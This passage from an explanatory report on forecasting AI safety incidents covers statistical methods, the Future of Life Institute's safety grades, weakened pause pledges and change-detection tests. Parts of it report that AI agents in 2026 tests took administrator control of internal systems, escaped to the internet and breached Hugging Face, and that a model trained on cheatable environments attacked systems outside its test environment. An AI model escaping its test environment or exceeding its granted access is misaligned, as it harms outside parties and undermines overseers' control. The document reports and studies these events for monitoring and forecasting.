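When outsiders do their own search, the overlap between their findings and the company's gives a rough estimate of how many incidents nobody has found. Suppose the company lists 20 incidents and outsiders find 10, of which 5 are on the company's list. The company has found half of the outsiders' cases. If it has also found half of all cases, the total is about 40, so about 15 are missing from both lists. This method, which ecologists use to count fish and birds, assumes that the two searches are independent. But both are likely to find the most conspicuous cases, which increases the overlap and makes the estimated total too low.

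### Correcting for incidents not yet reported

A forecaster can correct a recent incident count if she knows what share of incidents usually becomes public within a given time. Suppose 80 per cent of the incidents from three to six months ago are now public, but only 40 per cent of those from the past three months. If incidents occur evenly over the half-year, 60 per cent of them are public, so the half-year provides as much information as 3.6 months of full reporting.

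The obvious correction would divide developer A's 3 incidents by 0.6 to get 5, but it would leave developer B at zero. It is better to reduce the exposure in the gamma-Poisson formula:

(a + K) / (b + 0.6 × T)

The forecast for developer A rises from 1.67 to 1.92 (5/2.6), and B's rises from 0.67 to 0.77. The prior should also come from fully reported periods, or the reference class will have the same gap as the record.

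These forecasts cover incidents that will happen in the next half-year. A forecast of incidents that will become public in that time would leave out new incidents that stay hidden and include old ones that come to light. With A's estimated rate of 1.92 and 40 per cent of the past half-year's incidents still unreported, the forecaster should expect about 0.8 more incidents to emerge from that period. A newspaper might report one of them next spring as a new failure.

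The shares have to be estimated from past disclosures, and recent incidents make the lag look shorter than it is. At the end of November, any September incident that is already public has a lag of at most three months. September incidents with longer lags are not yet public, so the average leaves them out. One solution is to measure lags only for incidents old enough that nearly all late reports have arrived.

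This correction also assumes that companies will keep reporting at the same speed. They probably won't after a summer in which one disclosure prompted searches elsewhere and OpenAI adopted a new reporting procedure. The correction can't account for incidents that never become public. According to 24 Chasa, Hugging Face's chief executive told the UN Security Council that similar incidents had happened earlier without anyone disclosing them. Because there are few cases and reporting practices are changing, a forecaster should try several plausible values for the share of incidents that are public. For example, if only 30 per cent of the half-year's incidents were public, A's forecast would be 2.17.

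### Whether a fix worked

Developers usually improve their safeguards after an unusually bad period, after which incidents would probably have become less frequent anyway. Suppose developer A introduces new security measures after its 3 incidents and has 1 in the next half-year. The forecast without any new measures was 1.67, so two-thirds of the fall from 3 to 1 was to be expected from regression to the mean. Even if the measures did nothing, A would have had a 53 per cent chance of one incident or none.

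Ezra Hauer's 1997 book *Observational Before–After Studies in Road Safety* sets out the empirical Bayes correction that many road engineers now use when they treat a junction or put up a speed camera. The engineer first estimates the average number of crashes on similar roads with similar traffic. She then combines this average with the treated site's own record:

expected crashes = w × average for similar sites + (1 − w) × crashes at this site

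The weight w is b/(b + T), so this is the gamma-Poisson forecast in another form. For developer A, w is 2/3, and the formula gives 2/3 × 1 + 1/3 × 3, or 1.67. The engineer adjusts the result for changes in traffic and the general trend in crashes, then compares it with the number of crashes after the treatment.

The correction can be large. Britain's four-year evaluation of its safety-camera programme, published in 2005, analysed regression to the mean at a group of urban sites. It attributed roughly three-fifths of the fall in fatal and serious collisions there to regression, about a fifth to the cameras, and the rest to the general trend. The cameras still appeared to help, but a simple before-and-after comparison would have overstated their effect several times over.

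When a developer has had so few incidents, the correction leaves much uncertainty. If A's measures did nothing, A would have a (3/(3 + t))^5 chance of going t half-years without an incident. That chance falls below 5 per cent only after about 15 months at the same level of activity. By then A will probably have replaced both its models and its safeguards.

### The pauses and repairs of summer 2026

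Another failure soon after a fix is much stronger evidence about whether the fix worked than a quiet period is. On 5 July, OpenAI found that its agents had taken administrator-level control of an internal system. It made changes over two days and resumed its cybersecurity tests on 7 July. The next day, agents reached the public internet through another weakness, and the breach of Hugging Face followed.

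After discovering that breach, OpenAI stopped the evaluation involved. By 23 July it had shut down the family of internal models, except for one copy that it found and stopped six days later. Nolan (2026) reports that OpenAI also paused some training for two weeks in August. Anthropic paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, briefly paused its own, and suspended higher-risk training environments for several weeks. It also added a system that blocks a model's attempt to leave a test environment and alerts a person.

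The pauses themselves reduce exposure. If A stopped all high-risk testing for two months out of six and made no lasting improvement, its expected number of incidents would still fall from 1.67 to 1.11, and its chance of a clean half-year would rise from 24 to 37 per cent. A quiet August is little evidence that the new safeguards work, because A had paused many of the activities that had caused incidents.

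It is also hard to date the end of the "before" period. Anthropic began a company-wide security effort in early April and, in the same month, froze changes to its training environments for about a month. Both measures came before Anthropic knew of its three breaches, and some of the breaches happened after them. The company says this work missed evaluations, especially those run by third parties. A study that compared incident counts before and after August would include the April changes in the untreated period.

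There is also no obvious comparison group of companies that left their testing unchanged, because OpenAI, Anthropic, Irregular and AISI all stopped or changed tests within weeks of one another. If incidents fall everywhere in the next six months, the cause could be each company's own measures, Irregular's repairs, a general drop in risky testing or regression to the mean. Better monitoring could raise the count by detecting cases that companies would previously have missed.

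The summer's investigations can explain what went wrong but not how often it happens. METR and Redwood Research, two independent research groups, analysed the Hugging Face breach, but Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked them to look only at 7 to 13 July. METR (2026) says OpenAI invited its researchers back twice, the second time to give them a more complete set of transcripts. Even complete records from that week would give far too high an estimate of the usual rate of such incidents, since OpenAI chose the week because of the breach.

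A better comparison would count something more frequent than breaches, such as attempts to leave a test environment. A developer could apply the same monitor to transcripts from before and after the changes. A fall from 40 attempts in 10,000 runs to 20 in 10,000 comparable runs would be unlikely to happen by chance, whereas a fall from 3 breaches to 1 could easily be luck. Companies already have some of the necessary records. Anthropic has run automated monitors over recent transcripts, and OpenAI has reviewed millions of past runs.

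The runs would still need to be comparable, because a new model or an easier set of tasks could also reduce the number of attempts. The developer could make them comparable by giving the same model the same tasks in a sealed environment, with the new safeguards switched on in a randomly chosen half of the runs. OpenAI has made a broadly similar comparison, and reports that a model's tendency to compromise infrastructure in its cybersecurity test can fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model runs with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. That result is evidence about the public product's safeguards, which the agents in the July tests did not have.

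Anthropic tested a possible cause of the incidents by deliberately training a model on 80 environments that allowed cheating. In simulations, the model then attacked systems outside its test environment. The same model before this training, and several of Anthropic's public models, misbehaved less. This supports the view that removing such environments from training helps, but it doesn't measure how much Anthropic's own repairs have reduced incidents. Anthropic later acknowledged that its pre-release audits had not revealed misalignment as severe as that in the summer's incidents, so good results in simulations need to be confirmed in real runs.

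Outsiders may soon be able to check some of this. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that in November OpenAI agreed to give four evaluators access to its internal models and systems. METR will assess alignment and monitoring in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good results. To show whether the summer's changes worked, the evaluators would need to publish the number of high-risk runs as well as the number of failures, and count both the same way for the months before July.

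## Forecasting changes in safety grades and commitments

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has graded AI developers in four editions of its AI Safety Index since December 2024. Predicting that a company's next score will equal its last has worked about as well as any more elaborate forecast. Commitments need a different approach because a company can keep one for years and then suddenly drop it.

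### How the institute produces the grades

For the summer edition of the *AI Safety Index* (2026), Future of Life Institute staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June and organised it under 37 indicators, such as whether a company tests its models for dangerous capabilities and whether it has a public whistleblowing policy. The evidence came from company documents, safety benchmarks, news reports and a voluntary 35-question survey of the companies.

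The indicators belong to six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Seven outside experts graded the companies from A+ to F in the domains they knew about, weighting the indicators as they saw fit. The institute converted the letters to numbers, from 4.3 for an A+ to 0 for an F. It averaged the experts' grades within each domain, then averaged the six domains to get an overall score. A company that drops from C to F in one domain loses a third of a point overall.

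The institute keeps individual reviewers' grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate how much the reviewers disagreed or the standard error of a score. It also acknowledges that it can't independently verify companies' claims and that it has difficulty distinguishing a company with poor practices from one that discloses little.

Forecasters should predict the numerical scores, because letter grades can exaggerate small changes. OpenAI's score fell from 2.31 to 2.28 between the last two editions, just below the 2.3 that corresponds to a C+. The 2026 report gives OpenAI a C in its scorecard and a C+ in its text.

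### Four editions of scores

The first scores come from the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index 2024* (2024), and the 2025 scores come from the summer and winter editions of its *AI Safety Index* (both 2025). The table leaves out the French company Mistral, which reviewers have graded only once (0.33, an F).

| Company | December 2024 | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
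| Anthropic | 2.13 | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 1.32 | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.55 | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 0.65 | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) | 1.11 | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | – | 0.98 | 0.87 |
| xAI | 0.75 | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | – | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 |

The next table compares each edition with the one before, using only companies that appear in both. The slope is the average difference in later scores between two companies whose earlier scores were one point apart.

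| Editions compared | Companies | Correlation | Slope | Standard deviation, earlier | Standard deviation, later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 and summer 2025 | 6 | 0.81 | 1.10 | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| Summer 2025 and winter 2025 | 7 | 0.95 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.69 |
| Winter 2025 and summer 2026 | 8 | 0.96 | 1.15 | 0.68 | 0.82 |

Scores spread apart between winter 2025 and summer 2026. The three leaders lost at most 0.07 points each, while xAI lost 0.52 and DeepSeek 0.55, and both fell from a D to an F. Scores had also spread apart between the first two editions, but they converged between the second and the third (winter 2025), when the average lead of the top three over the other four companies graded both times narrowed from 1.35 points to 1.25. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025), the institute's press release for the winter 2025 edition,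 nevertheless had a headline announcing that the top performers were widening the gap.

Eight companies are too few to show whether the latest widening is part of a pattern. The slope of 1.15 has a 95 per cent range of 0.80 to 1.51, so the data are compatible with companies generally converging, spreading apart or doing neither.

The correlation of 0.96, like the 0.91 for deployment simulation, comes mostly from large, lasting differences, here between the three leaders and the other five companies. Those five scored within 0.2 points of one another in winter 2025, and the correlation between their scores then and their next scores was only 0.14.

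### Three forecasts for summer 2026

In December 2025, a forecaster could have predicted the next scores in at least three ways. She could have assumed no change, shrunk each score towards the average of 1.56 using the previous slope of 0.81 as the weight, or assumed that each company would gain or lose as many points as it had last time.

| Company | No change | Shrinkage | Same trend | Actual |
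|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.67 | 2.46 | 2.70 | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 2.31 | 2.17 | 2.52 | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | 2.08 | 1.98 | 2.40 | 2.01 |
| Meta | 1.10 | 1.19 | 1.14 | 1.32 |
| Z.ai | 1.12 | 1.20 | 1.62 | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 1.09 | – | 0.87 |
| xAI | 1.17 | 1.24 | 1.11 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 1.02 | 1.12 | 1.67 | 0.47 |
| Average error, without Alibaba Cloud | 0.23 | 0.29 | 0.46 | |

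Assuming no change worked best. Shrinkage raised the forecasts for all five companies below the average, but four of those companies' scores then fell. The forecaster could reasonably have shrunk the scores less. The slope of 0.81 was low partly because scores had converged that autumn, and she had no strong reason to expect them to converge again. If she had used the correlation of 0.95 as the weight, her average error would have been 0.24, almost the same as if she had assumed no change.

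Extending the trend did worst, mainly because it predicted that DeepSeek would gain another 0.65 points. It would also have done badly one edition earlier, with an average error of 0.51 for the six companies that had a trend to extend, compared with 0.19 for predicting no change.

Extrapolating a trend from two scores gives poor forecasts because it magnifies noise. Suppose a company's practices stay the same and each score contains independent noise with variance v. The error of a no-change forecast is the difference between two noisy scores, so its variance is 2v. The trend forecast is twice the latest score minus the one before, so its variance is 4v + v, and noise in the outcome adds another v. The total is 6v, three times that of the no-change forecast. For the summer 2026 scores, the trend forecast's squared error was 3.6 times the no-change forecast's, about what we would expect if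 most of the previous changes had been noise. A trend forecast can still be more accurate when companies are steadily improving or declining.

### Changes in the index itself

A score can change because the company or the index changed. The number of indicators fell from 42 in the first edition to 33 or 34 in the second (the institute has given both figures), then rose to 35 in the third and 37 in the fourth. The number of reviewers went from seven to six, then eight, then seven.

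Two reviewers left and one joined between winter 2025 and summer 2026. Suppose the two who left had graded DeepSeek a full letter higher than the other six did, and the newcomer agreed with the six. If everyone graded every domain, DeepSeek's score would have fallen by 0.25, nearly half of its actual fall, even if the company had changed nothing. Only the institute can check whether something like this happened.

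Reviewers' standards probably affect grades most for companies that publish little. The Future of Life Institute reports that reviewers disagreed about how to treat missing evidence on governance. Some found little to evaluate at DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, while others noted that nobody had reported whistleblowers or retaliation there. In the same edition, governance grades fell at xAI, Z.ai, DeepSeek and Alibaba Cloud. It seems more likely that reviewers had become less generous about missing evidence than that governance had declined at all four companies in half a year.

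The convergence in winter 2025 may also have come from a change in the index itself. Reviewers for that edition received a new briefing on Chinese regulation, so that they wouldn't judge Chinese companies by the American and British custom of publishing voluntary safety policies. Z.ai and DeepSeek gained 0.50 and 0.65 points, while the other five companies gained 0.11 on average. Without the two Chinese companies, the slope would have been 1.06 instead of 0.81, and the scores would have spread apart slightly. But reviewers received a similar briefing in 2026, and DeepSeek still lost most of its gain, so the briefing can't be the whole explanation.

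Survey participation also changed. Meta answered the 2026 survey after not answering the previous one, and it was the only company whose score rose. xAI answered the previous survey but not the 2026 one, and its score had the second-largest fall. Its grades fell most in governance and information sharing. Nearly half the survey questions concern whistleblowing, which is part of governance, and answering the survey is itself an indicator under information sharing. But DeepSeek answered neither survey and its score fell even further than xAI's, so not answering doesn't by itself explain the falls.

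The two new indicators, on major safety incidents and military use, explain less of xAI's fall because both are in the current harms domain, where xAI already had an F. They may have hurt Meta, whose grade in that domain fell from D+ to D- after reviewers cited a $375 million jury finding over children's safety.

A forecaster can handle some of this by predicting domain grades separately and asking in advance which companies will answer the survey. The institute could do more by having the reviewers who grade the new evidence files also regrade a few old ones. If DeepSeek's 2025 file now received an F, the different result would come from a change in grading.

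The institute stopped collecting evidence for the summer edition more than a month before OpenAI's agents breached Hugging Face. None of the current scores reflects that breach, which is among the new events the institute can consider for the next edition.

### Transparency scores that rose and then fell

Researchers at Stanford and other universities publish a similar series, the Foundation Model Transparency Index, which scores companies on how much they disclose about their models. A company gets one point for each of 100 indicators it satisfies, such as revealing the sources of its training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) reports average scores of 37 in 2023, 58 in 2024 and 41 in 2025.

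Someone who extended the trend in 2024 would have predicted an average of 79 for 2025, which is 38 points too high. A forecast of no change would have been 17 points too high. Predicting a return to the 2023 average would have been best, but nobody could have been confident of that from two editions.

Much of the rise and fall came from changes in how the researchers collected and scored information. In 2024 they began asking companies to submit reports, in which companies disclosed new information on an average of 16.6 indicators each. In 2025 the researchers replaced many indicators and made several harder to satisfy. They also added four companies with low scores: DeepSeek, Alibaba, xAI and Midjourney. Without these four, the 2025 average would have been 49, so adding them accounts for about half of the fall.

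Some companies became less open. AI21 Labs published the computing power and energy it used for training in 2024, but not in 2025. Meta's score fell by 29 points and Mistral's by 37, while Amazon's fell by only 2. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025) reports that the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit reports fell from 74 to 30 per cent. The researchers had contacted more companies by then, so the fall was smaller among companies scored in both years. All nine of these submitted a report in 2024, and seven did in 2025.

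Rankings were also less stable than in the AI Safety Index. Among the six companies scored in all three years, Meta and OpenAI were first and second in 2023 but last and second to last in 2025. AI21 Labs and Anthropic moved from the lower half to the top two places. The rank correlation between 2023 and 2025 was roughly −0.6. The AI Safety Index's editions are about six months apart and its three leaders are far ahead of the rest, so a forecaster who had seen only that index might have concluded that companies' positions hardly change.

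### The weakened pause pledges

A company's commitments don't have the noise that affects grades. A pledge stays in force until the company changes or breaks it, and there is no reason to expect a withdrawn pledge to return at the next edition. Forecasting no change will therefore be right in most half-years but will miss the important one, when a company changes or breaks a pledge.

Several developers had pledged to pause development if their models approached specified danger thresholds before adequate safeguards were ready. The Future of Life Institute reports that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped these pledges.

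Anthropic made its change in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which took effect on 24 February 2026. The policy sets out the safeguards Anthropic requires as its models become more capable. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (February 2026) reported that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. One of the index's reviewers described the change as a retreat from a commitment to pause unilaterally to a commitment to consider pausing, depending on what competitors do.

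According to the reviewers, OpenAI's updated Preparedness Framework also lets the company adjust its requirements in response to competitors. They say that Google DeepMind effectively voided the pause commitments in earlier versions of its framework, and that Meta has backslid on its own commitments.

Some of the companies cite competition as their reason. If one developer pauses alone, its rivals may carry on, and the developer loses its lead without making anyone safer. This argument is strongest when the rivals are less careful and would not be swayed by the pause. The reviewers reply that if every company may relax its rules whenever a competitor does, they all have an incentive to keep weakening them. One reviewer said that Anthropic's retreat had undermined safety frameworks across the industry, and Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports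 that the panel described the changes as "moving the goalposts".

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist on the panel, said in a statement published with the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) that companies now plan to release new systems even when doing so is demonstrably unsafe. The changes to the pledges don't establish this, because a company that reserves the right to relax a rule under competition may not plan to use it.

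The grades barely reflected the retreat from earlier commitments. Anthropic's grade for safety frameworks rose from C+ to B- in the edition that criticised it for weakening its pledge, and Meta's rose from D+ to C-. OpenAI's stayed at C+, and only Google DeepMind's fell, from C+ to C. Reviewers give one grade for the whole framework, so more detailed risk assessments or promises of outside audits can outweigh a dropped pledge. Finding out whether a company has kept a particular commitment in its framework requires comparing the old and new versions.

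### Earlier signs

There were warnings before February 2026. In December 2024, reviewers for the first AI Safety Index said that companies without independent oversight couldn't resist profit-driven incentives to cut corners. In July 2025, the two-page summary of the next edition, the Future of Life Institute's *FLI AI Safety Index* (2025), said that companies had already abandoned earlier voluntary commitments. These warnings were correct but too general to help a forecaster predict which company would weaken which pledge, or when.

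The difficulty of keeping a pledge is probably a better sign of whether it will change. A promise to pause at a threshold requires nothing of a developer while the threshold is far away. By December 2025, Wan and colleagues reported that several companies had said they needed safeguards to reduce biological risks enough for release. Their models had become dangerous enough for safety rules to affect launches, so a promise to pause had become harder to keep.

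Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all once banned military uses of their models, but gradually reversed those bans between 2024 and 2026. This was a further sign that they might weaken their pause pledges, which all four then did.

Anthropic weakened its pledge despite having the best overall score in every edition and the highest governance grade of any company in winter 2025. A forecaster who had used these grades to judge how likely Anthropic was to keep its pledge would have been surprised. However, these signs are all hard to test properly because all four companies weakened their pledges. No similar company kept a pause pledge under the same pressure, so nobody can check whether the signs would have been absent in that case.

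### A rough base rate

The four editions of the index give enough detail to follow a few promises and restrictions over time.

| Commitment | Companies | Position in the summer 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a whistleblowing policy "soon" (winter 2025) | Anthropic | Published |
| Publish a safety framework, promised at the 2024 Seoul summit | Z.ai | Not published |
| Pause if models approach danger thresholds | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta | Weakened or dropped |
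| Ban military uses | Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta | Reversed |

Counting each company separately, only one of these ten commitments survived or was fulfilled. That rate is far too low to use as a base rate for all commitments, because the index emphasizes reversals and doesn't list every promise that companies kept. The table suggests that companies find it easier to publish a document than to give up revenue or a competitive lead, so a forecaster should use a different reference class for each kind of promise.

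Four out of four companies have weakened burdensome pledges that bound them alone. From this record, Laplace's rule gives a fifth company with such a pledge a (4 + 1)/(4 + 2), or 83 per cent, chance of weakening it. But the four decisions were not independent, since companies cited one another's behaviour. If they count as a single case, the chance is (1 + 1)/(1 + 2), or 67 per cent. The rule does not estimate how soon the fifth company would weaken its pledge.

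A forecaster can estimate the timing by asking when the pledge will start to cost something. Suppose she thinks a company has a 60 per cent chance of reaching its danger threshold within a year. She gives it a 50 per cent chance of weakening the pledge if it does, and 5 per cent if it doesn't. The chance that the company weakens its pledge within the year is then

0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.32

If the company announces in March that it has reached the threshold, she should raise her forecast to 50 per cent at once, even though the text of the pledge hasn't changed. All three inputs are guesses, but she can revise each as evidence arrives.

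### Pledging to pause and pausing

Companies can also make new commitments that are too vague to forecast easily. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI both endorsed the option of slowing or pausing frontier development, and Google DeepMind's chief executive said he would support a pause. The Future of Life Institute points out that each of these proposals requires several well-funded companies, including some in the United States and China, to stop at the same time on terms that others can verify. No company has promised to pause first, and the proposals don't define what would start a pause, what would end it or who would decide.

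A company can also do more or less than it pledged. OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some training or testing in the summer of 2026 after the breaches by their agents, although they had already weakened their pledges. A forecaster could therefore reasonably give a much higher probability to "Will Anthropic suspend training of its most capable model for at least two weeks by July 2027?" than to "Will Anthropic restore its unconditional pause pledge by July 2027?"

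## Telling a real change from a fluctuation

Pulling a forecast towards a developer's past incident rate makes it worse if that rate has changed. After a burst of incidents, a forecaster therefore has to judge whether the rate has changed or chance alone produced the burst. For example, a developer might have two incidents in one year, with quarterly counts of 1, 0, 1 and 0, and then three in the first quarter of the next.

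### How surprising the burst is

If the old rate was exactly 0.5 incidents a quarter, the chance of three or more in one quarter is 1.4 per cent. But two incidents can't establish the rate that precisely. A fairer calculation starts from the total of five incidents in five quarters. If the rate never changed, each incident had a one in five chance of falling in the latest quarter, and the chance that at least three did so is

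10 × 0.2³ × 0.8² + 5 × 0.2⁴ × 0.8 + 0.2⁵ = 0.058

The result, 5.8 per cent, is four times the first figure because last year's two incidents are also compatible with a higher rate.

The burst is less surprising still if the forecaster was watching many developers. Ten developers followed for four quarters give 40 chances of a false alarm. Even if each has a known, unchanging rate of 0.5 incidents a quarter, the chance that at least one has a quarter with three or more incidents is 1 − (1 − 0.0144)^40, or 44 per cent. Waiting for four incidents instead of three would cut this to 7 per cent. But if a developer's rate really rose to 2 a quarter, only 14 per cent of its quarters would set off the alarm, compared with 32 per cent at the three-incident threshold.

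### Comparing "same rate" with "new rate"

None of these percentages is the probability that the rate has changed. To calculate that, the forecaster also needs to know how likely a change was beforehand and what rates a change tends to produce. She can then multiply the prior odds of a change by the Bayes factor, which is the probability of the latest count if the rate has changed divided by the probability of that count if the rate has stayed the same.

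For "same rate", she can use the gamma-Poisson model. Suppose comparable developers average 0.5 incidents a quarter and she gives this average the weight of four quarters. With last year's record added, she has the equivalent of 4 incidents in 8 quarters, and the probability of exactly three in the next quarter is

20 × (8/9)⁴ × (1/9)³ = 0.017

For "new rate", suppose she thinks that changed rates average 2 a quarter but vary widely, following an exponential distribution. The probability of exactly three is then

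(1/3) × (2/3)³ = 0.099

The Bayes factor is 5.8. Her conclusion still depends heavily on the prior probability.

| Chance of a change beforehand | Chance after the three incidents | Forecast for the next quarter |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 11% | 1.0 |
| 10% | 39% | 1.5 |
| 40% | 79% | 2.3 |

She can forecast the number of incidents without deciding whether the rate changed. The forecast is the average of the 0.78 incidents expected if it didn't change and the 2.67 expected if it did, each weighted by the probability of that case.

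The Bayes factor also depends on what she expects a new rate to look like. If she expects it to resemble the rates of comparable developers, the probability of three incidents under "new rate" is 2.0 per cent and the Bayes factor falls to 1.2. The burst is then almost no evidence of a change, because three incidents would be nearly as unlikely under a new rate as under the old one.

### Facts that justify expecting a break

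A prior of 10 per cent suits a developer whose rate changes about once in ten quarters. Outside facts can justify a much higher prior before any change appears in the counts. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists places where a deployed system can drift, including the users' prompts, the model, its tools and the rules on what it refuses. Outsiders cannot see some of these changes. According to *Test Before You Deploy* (2026), providers update a model's weights, safety policies and servers while customers keep using the same address to reach it.

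Changing the software a model runs in can change its behaviour. In *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, Parikh (2026) gave coding agents instructions that contradicted their project's documentation. Some agents always followed the instructions without mentioning the contradiction and others never did, and the same model could behave differently in different software.

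When reporting rules change, the forecaster should correct the expected count before testing for a change in conduct, because the new rules alter the number of public incidents even if the developer behaves as before. If a new disclosure policy doubles the share of incidents that become public, the expected count rises from 0.5 to 1 a quarter, and the chance of three or more incidents in a quarter rises to 8 per cent.

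The people judging a model can change too. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, studied 1.26 million blind votes from May 2023 to August 2024 on the voting site Chatbot Arena. They kept only pairs of models whose versions were fixed. On average, voters rated both answers as bad in 17 per cent of these votes. For the same pair, that share rose by 1.7 percentage points a month, and individual voters became harsher over time. In 2024, the stronger model's share of the votes that picked a winner showed no trend. A forecaster who tracked only the "both bad" votes would have concluded that unchanged models were getting worse.

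Chen and colleagues removed most of this drift by estimating each month's harshness from votes on other models and subtracting it. This cut the average model's monthly trend from 1.40 points to 0.19.

Companies change something in most quarters, so a forecaster who looks for an explanation after a burst will usually find one. She should decide in advance which facts would raise her prior, and by how much.

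### A running total

CUSUM, short for cumulative sum, is a method that the statistician E. S. Page published in 1954. It adds up recent excesses, so several moderately bad quarters can trigger an alarm as well as one very bad quarter. The forecaster supplies each new count x, an allowance k and an alarm threshold h. After each quarter she updates the total S:

new S = max(0, old S + x − k)

She raises the alarm when S reaches h. The best allowance lies between the old rate λ₀ and the rate λ₁ that she wants to detect:

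k = (λ₁ − λ₀) / ln(λ₁ / λ₀)

For a rise from 0.5 to 2, this gives 1.08, which rounds to 1. The total stays at zero throughout last year and then jumps to 2, which triggers an alarm at a threshold of 2 but not at 3. If the next quarter had two incidents, the total would reach 3.

*Non-partitioned e-detectors for nonparametric sequential change detection* (2026) describes the two competing aims of any such detector: to raise few false alarms and to detect a real change quickly. The table shows the trade-off for this developer, starting from a total of zero.

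| Alarm rule | Average time to a false alarm, at 0.5 a quarter | Average time to an alarm after a rise to 2 a quarter |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more incidents in a quarter | 70 quarters | 3.1 quarters |
| Four or more incidents in a quarter | 571 quarters | 7.0 quarters |
| CUSUM, threshold 2 | 46 quarters | 2.5 quarters |
| CUSUM, threshold 3 | 174 quarters | 3.5 quarters |

A forecaster who watches ten developers with a threshold of 2 would get a false alarm about every 14 months. With a threshold of 3, false alarms would come about every four years, but the forecaster would detect a real rise one quarter later on average.

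These figures are correct only if the old rate was 0.5. Last year's two incidents are too few to rule out a rate of 0.8, at which the lower threshold would give a false alarm every 14 quarters instead of every 46.

Smaller changes take longer to detect. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) tested CUSUM on programs that flag unsafe messages, with thresholds set for a 5 per cent false-alarm rate. When a new kind of traffic made up 12 per cent of the messages, the alarm came after 88 steps. At 4 per cent, the smallest share that CUSUM could reliably detect, it came after 931. But the calibration was fragile. In another experiment with more extreme values in the data, the false-alarm rate rose to 100 per cent in one run and barely changed in a nominally identical run.

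Thresholds may also fail to carry over from one model to another. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) used a CUSUM rule, tuned on GPT-4o-mini, to look for decline within long conversations. The rule detected 6 of 18 declining conversations with Llama-3 70B and 1 of 18 with Gemma 3 12B. The decline began with the first exchange, so the rule had no normal period to compare with.

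### A test that allows repeated looks

An ordinary test at the 5 per cent level has a 5 per cent false-alarm rate if the forecaster runs it once. If she repeats it every week as data arrive, the chance of at least one false alarm keeps growing. Statisticians avoid this by treating the test as a series of bets against "no change".

The forecaster starts with an imaginary stake of 1. Each quarter she multiplies it by the probability of the new count at the rate she suspects, divided by its probability at the old rate. For rates of 2 and 0.5, the multiplier is

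4^x × e^(−1.5)

A quarter with no incidents multiplies her stake by 0.22, and a quarter with three multiplies it by 14.3. If the old incident rate still holds, the multiplier averages 1, so she can't expect to profit. The chance that her stake ever reaches 20 times its starting value is then at most 1 in 20, however often she checks. She therefore raises the alarm when it reaches 20 times its starting value, or 1/α times for a false-alarm limit of α.

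If she had planned to start betting this year, she would have 14.3 after the burst, which would not trigger an alarm. Another quarter with two incidents would raise that to 51, while a quarter with none would bring it back down to 3.2. She can't choose the starting date after seeing the burst, because the guarantee covers only bets placed in advance.

Starting early is also a problem. If she had begun a year ago, the quiet quarters would have reduced her stake to 0.04, and the burst would have raised it only to 0.57. *E-detectors* (2022) adapts the method to changes that could begin at any time. In one version, she places a new bet of 1 every quarter and adds up the current values of all her bets. Here they total 21.5, just above the alarm threshold of 20. The guarantee is weaker, however, because it is only that false alarms will be at least 20 quarters apart on average.

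*An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) uses betting to compare a model with an earlier version of itself. Both versions answer the same stream of prompts, and an automated scorer rates each answer, for example for toxicity. A small neural network trained on past scores bets on how the next pair of scores will differ. The auditor can set a tolerance so that trivial differences don't trigger an alarm.

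To test the method, Richter and colleagues gradually removed the safety training from three open models, saving ten versions of each along the way. With a limit of 2,000 answers, they detected even the versions of Llama 3 closest to the original almost 80 per cent of the time. Detecting more heavily altered versions took fewer answers. When the model had not changed, the false alarm rate stayed below 5 per cent.

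A developer that runs two versions at the same time can test for a change without knowing the old rate. *Anytime-Valid Inference for Multinomial Count Data* (2020) gives a test for this arrangement, which software companies use to check whether a new release produces more errors. In one example, the test took less than a second to detect a fall in an event's rate. Few safety incidents are common enough for a change to be detected that quickly, but a chatbot's minor failures may be.

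### How much of the old record to keep

A forecaster who suspects a change can use the whole record, use only the latest quarter, or gradually reduce the weight of older quarters. Suppose she halves the weight with each quarter of age. Her estimate from the series 1, 0, 1, 0, 3 is

(3 + 0.25 × 1 + 0.0625 × 1) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + 0.125 + 0.0625) = 1.7

The table compares this estimate with the alternatives and gives each method's typical (root-mean-square) error if the true rate stayed at 0.5 and if it rose to 2 after the first four quarters.

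| Method | Estimate from this series | Error with no change | Error one quarter after the rise | Error four quarters after the rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep everything | 1.0 | 0.32 | 1.26 | 0.85 |
| Latest quarter only | 3.0 | 0.71 | 1.41 | 1.41 |
| Halve the weight each quarter | 1.7 | 0.42 | 1.05 | 0.82 |

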